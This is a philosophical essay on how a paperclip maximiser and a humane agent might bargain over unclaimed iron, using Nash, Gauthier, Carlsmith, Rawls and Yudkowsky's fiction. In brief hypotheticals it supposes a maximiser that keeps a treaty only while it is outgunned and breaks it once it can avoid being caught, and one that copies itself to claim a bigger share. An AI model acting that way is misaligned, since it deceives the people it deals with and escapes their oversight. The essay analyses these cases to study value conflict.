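John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) describes a bargain between two parties who need not share any values. Each party has a measure of how much it wants each outcome, and a fallback, which is what it expects if the talks fail. Nash set four conditions for a solution:

1. No other possible deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
2. If the two sides are in identical positions, they do equally well.
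3. The units in which we measure either side's wants make no difference.
4. Taking away deals that the parties would have passed over anyway doesn't change the deal they reach.

He proved that only one rule meets all four. Under that rule, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from that side's own fallback.

Suppose both agents value iron in proportion to its amount, so that 50 tonnes would build a hospital half as big and half as good as 100 tonnes would. Fighting would destroy half the pile, and the winner would keep the other 50 tonnes. If the odds are even, each side expects 25 tonnes from a fight. If a deal gives the humane agent *h* tonnes, it gains *h* − 25 compared with fighting, and the maximiser gains (100 − *h*) − 25, or 75 − *h*. The product of these gains, (*h* − 25)(75 − *h*), is largest when *h* is 50, where it equals 25 × 25,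 or 625. Giving the humane agent 60 tonnes would lower the product to 35 × 15, or 525.

When both sides value iron in this way, the solution gives each what it expected from a fight, plus half the iron they save by not fighting.

| If they fight | Expected by humane agent | Expected by maximiser | Deal (humane agent–maximiser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, half the iron lost | 25 | 25 | 50–50 |
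| Maximiser wins nine times in ten, half lost | 5 | 45 | 30–70 |
| Maximiser certain to win, half lost | 0 | 50 | 25–75 |
| Maximiser certain to win, nothing lost | 0 | 100 | 0–100 |

In the third row the humane agent has no chance of winning, but it gets 25 tonnes because beating it would use a lot of resources. In the last row avoiding a fight saves no resources, so the maximiser has no reason to offer anything.

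The number of patients has no effect on these figures. If the hospital could treat 200,000 people a year instead of 20,000, the humane agent would value every amount of iron ten times as much, but by the third condition the split would stay the same. The rule can therefore be used here without anyone having to say how many paperclips a patient is worth.

Greater need can even make the humane agent's position worse. Suppose the hospital is useless unless it gets all 100 tonnes. A fight that destroys half the iron would then be worth nothing to the humane agent, even if it won. The maximiser would still expect 25 tonnes from fighting at even odds. The two could agree to draw lots for the whole pile, but Nash's rule would give the humane agent only a 37.5% chance of winning.

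A bargain like this ends the fighting but doesn't resolve the disagreement in plan. The humane agent accepts 50 tonnes while still thinking all the iron should have gone to the hospital. The peace also depends on each side's chances of winning a fight. If the maximiser later builds better weapons and would win nine times in ten, it can demand another 20 tonnes.

Humans may need such bargains too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people will come to want to promote what is good, whatever that turns out to be. It rejects two arguments for optimism, one based on how much people already agree about morality and the other on past moral progress.

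### Gauthier's morality for bargainers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that the right kind of bargain is itself morality, rather than a substitute for it. He started by assuming agents who take no interest in one another's interests, an assumption that fits the maximiser better than it fits most people.

Such agents can still gain by accepting limits on what they do. Suppose each of our two agents can turn ten tonnes of its own iron into guns. Having guns is an advantage whatever the other side does, so both arm, and they end up with the same odds as before and ten tonnes less iron each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice is not to cooperate, but both would do better if both cooperated. The two agents would gain from a promise not to arm, provided they kept it.

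Gauthier therefore had to explain why an agent should keep a promise when it would gain more by breaking it. He compared an agent disposed to break any promise as soon as it would gain by doing so with one disposed to keep its promises to those it expects to keep theirs. If others can tell the two kinds apart, even imperfectly, they will prefer to deal with the second kind, which may end up better off. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to acquire the second disposition and to act on it even when cheating would bring more. A machine might convince others that it has this disposition more easily than a person could, because they could inspect its program. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that makes promise-keeping a final goal.

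Gauthier's argument is the strongest case for saying that the maximiser and the humane agent could share a morality. Korsgaard's argument requires the maximiser to treat other people's needs as reasons, and Smith's requires it to want every agent to flourish as an agent. Gauthier's requires only that it want paperclips and have neighbours worth dealing with. The resulting rules restrain both parties, and each can justify them to the other by appealing to what the other already wants.

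The obvious objection is that the terms depend on each side's power. Few people would say that the humane agent deserves only 30 tonnes because it is bad at fighting. The patients can't fight or trade at all, and they count in the bargain only because the humane agent wants to treat them. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser could reach a perfect agreement under which every patient died. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage, and many readers will conclude that what he described isn't morality.

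Gauthier did have an answer to the complaint about power, which concerns the point where bargaining starts. John Locke had held that someone who takes unowned land must leave enough, and as good, for others. Gauthier adapted this into a rule that nobody may bring to the bargain anything gained by making others worse off than they would have been without him. The spoils of a fight are gains of that kind. If neither agent may count them, both start from zero, and the iron splits 50–50 in every row of the table. (Gauthier used his own rule of division in place of Nash's, but the two give the same results in these examples.)

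To show why rational agents would accept this starting point, Gauthier told a story about masters and slaves. The masters realise that forcing people to work is expensive, so they offer to free the slaves if they keep serving. The slaves accept, but once they are free they see no reason to serve, because only the threat of force had made the deal attractive. He thought that rational agents would willingly keep only bargains that started without coercion. An agent known to honour promises made under threat would invite more threats.

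The freed slaves can withhold their labour, so their former masters have to offer them better terms. In the last row of the table, the humane agent has nothing to withhold that the maximiser needs, whether labour, a signature or goodwill. Starting from zero would leave the maximiser with 50 million fewer paperclips and bring it nothing in return. Gauthier's rule therefore doesn't bind the maximiser if it binds agents only because following it is to their advantage. If the rule binds them because coercion is wrong, Gauthier has assumed a moral claim that the maximiser doesn't accept.

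An all-powerful maximiser might have a stranger reason to leave some iron. Some decision theorists argue that you should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if your opponent is similar enough to you, because your cooperating makes it more likely that your opponent will too. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends this to civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe or multiverse. If the maximiser spares iron for a hospital here, that may make it more likely that an all-powerful humane agent elsewhere, reasoning in a similar way, spares iron for paperclips. The maximiser would still be acting for the sake of paperclips. The argument doesn't require the maximiser and the humane agent here to have equal power, but it does depend on a disputed theory of rational choice and a universe with suitable partners in it.

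### When the other side has a conscience

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) imagines a harder negotiation than the one over the iron, though it isn't evidence for his metaethics, which he wrote it partly to illustrate. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship and an alien ship meet near an exploded star, and the aliens have left themselves open to attack. Akon, who leads the humans, reasons that a species must understand the prisoner's dilemma to have colonised space, so he leaves his own ship open to attack too, and neither ship fires.

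The aliens then send a message saying that the humans must eat babies, since they haven't attacked. Neither crew has attacked the other, and the aliens take this restraint as a sign of good character, which for them includes eating children. Their ancestors had far more offspring than they could feed, and their tribes punished any parent who spared its own children from being eaten. Their feelings about honour and friendship grew out of this practice, and their word for "good" literally means to eat children, who are old enough to talk and who scream. When one of the humans asks whether they could persuade the aliens that this is wrong, the officer responsible for the crew's sanity doubts it. He says later that the aliens aren't asking the same question as humans, whichever word the translation program matches with "should".

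A second alien species arrives, which has abolished its own pain and finds human suffering unbearable. Its envoy asks why the humans haven't disabled the baby-eaters' ship. Akon answers that the baby-eaters didn't disable the humans' ship, and the envoy infers that humans believe in symmetry. Her species then proposes that all three change. Humans would give up pain and heartbreak, the baby-eaters would eat only infants that weren't yet conscious, and the envoy's species would take up human art and humour. Humans and the envoy's species would also start eating such infants. The baby-eaters refuse, and the envoy's species, by far the strongest of the three, resolves to change them anyway. In one ending the humans submit. In the other, the crew blows up a human colony's star to close the route to Earth, though there is time to evacuate only some of the fifteen billion people in the system.

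All three species have sympathy and some sense of fairness, which makes them harder to reconcile. Each cares what happens to the others' children, so they can't make peace by dividing up territory. The maximiser doesn't care how humans bring up their children. It only wants iron, and it would accept a large enough share for as long as it stood to lose more than it gained by fighting for the rest.

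### Neighbours who like paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do with what is properly theirs. He thinks human ethics, especially the liberal tradition, already includes a good deal of thought about them. He imagines a sect of people who are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and who spend their money on paperclips. They keep the paperclips in boxes in their gardens, and the richer ones own warehouses. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors, even if everyone else thought the paperclips were a waste.

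So the humane agent might judge it right, in its own sense of the word, to let a maximiser make paperclips out of its own iron. Carlsmith leaves many questions open, including how much of that iron a government could tax for hospitals. But the 100 tonnes in our example belong to nobody yet, so respect for property doesn't settle how the two agents should divide them. Carlsmith compares a contest over unclaimed resources to two countries racing to settle an uninhabited territory. He distinguishes this from defending one's home against an invader, which justifies much more violence.

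He doesn't think obeying the law is enough. If the sect prospered lawfully until nearly all the resources within reach went into paperclips, he would call it a catastrophic waste, because a world where everyone respects property could still contain no love or joy.

For Carlsmith, being nice to others includes giving their preferences some weight for their own sake. If we reversed the last row of the table, so that the humane agent was certain to win without losses, Nash's rule would give it all 100 tonnes. But a nice agent might leave the maximiser a few tonnes simply because the maximiser wants them. If the maximiser were certain to win without losses, it would leave the humane agent nothing, unless leaving some led to more paperclips.

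Carlsmith doesn't claim that many kinds of agent would converge on this ethic, or that it is neutral between different values. He observes that its practical benefits often depend on the parties having comparable power. He thinks humans and AIs may yet have comparable power at crucial stages, so humans shouldn't dismiss those benefits. The past benefits of tolerance and fair dealing also help to explain why people came to value them for their own sake, and people can therefore go on valuing them where they no longer bring those benefits.

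### Keeping the same rules for different reasons

Suppose the two agents sign a treaty that gives them 50 tonnes each and forbids raids. The word "permitted" now refers to the same acts for both of them. If they disagreed about whether scrap from the wire mill counts towards the 50 tonnes, one of them would be mistaken, and an arbitrator could show it from the treaty's text. Their dispute meets both of Yudkowsky's conditions for a disagreement, and an argument could resolve it. In this limited sense they share standards, as two chess players do.

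Whether these standards amount to a thin notion of "right" depends on why each side keeps to them. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), contrasted a *modus vivendi*, which each side observes only while the balance of power makes this worthwhile, with an "overlapping consensus", which each side supports for its own moral reasons and would still support if it became stronger. The humane agent could keep the treaty for moral reasons, but an ordinary maximiser could keep it only as a *modus vivendi*. It will take the other 50 tonnes as soon as it can do so without being caught, even though it knows that the treaty forbids this.

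A maximiser that followed Gauthier's argument and rebuilt itself to keep its promises would leave the iron where it was. This is the closest the two agents can get to a common morality through bargaining. But the rebuilt machine would want something besides paperclips for its own sake, so it would no longer strictly be a paperclip maximiser, even though it had made the change to get more paperclips.

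The two might also try to agree on a general principle for future finds, such as equal shares. They would then have to decide what to count. A reader's comment in *Giving N people each 1/Nth is nonetheless a fair sort of thing* points out that one could divide a pie equally by person, by body weight or by metabolic rate. A commenter on the dialogue about Zaire asked why he didn't split himself in two, let each half collect a quarter of the pie, and then merge. Zaire can't do this, but software can copy itself. If shares go by the number of agents, a maximiser running as nine copies could claim 90 tonnes out of every 100. The humane agent would appeal to the purpose of fairness to argue that copies made to gain a larger share shouldn't count and that the patients should. The maximiser would support whichever way of counting brought it more wire.
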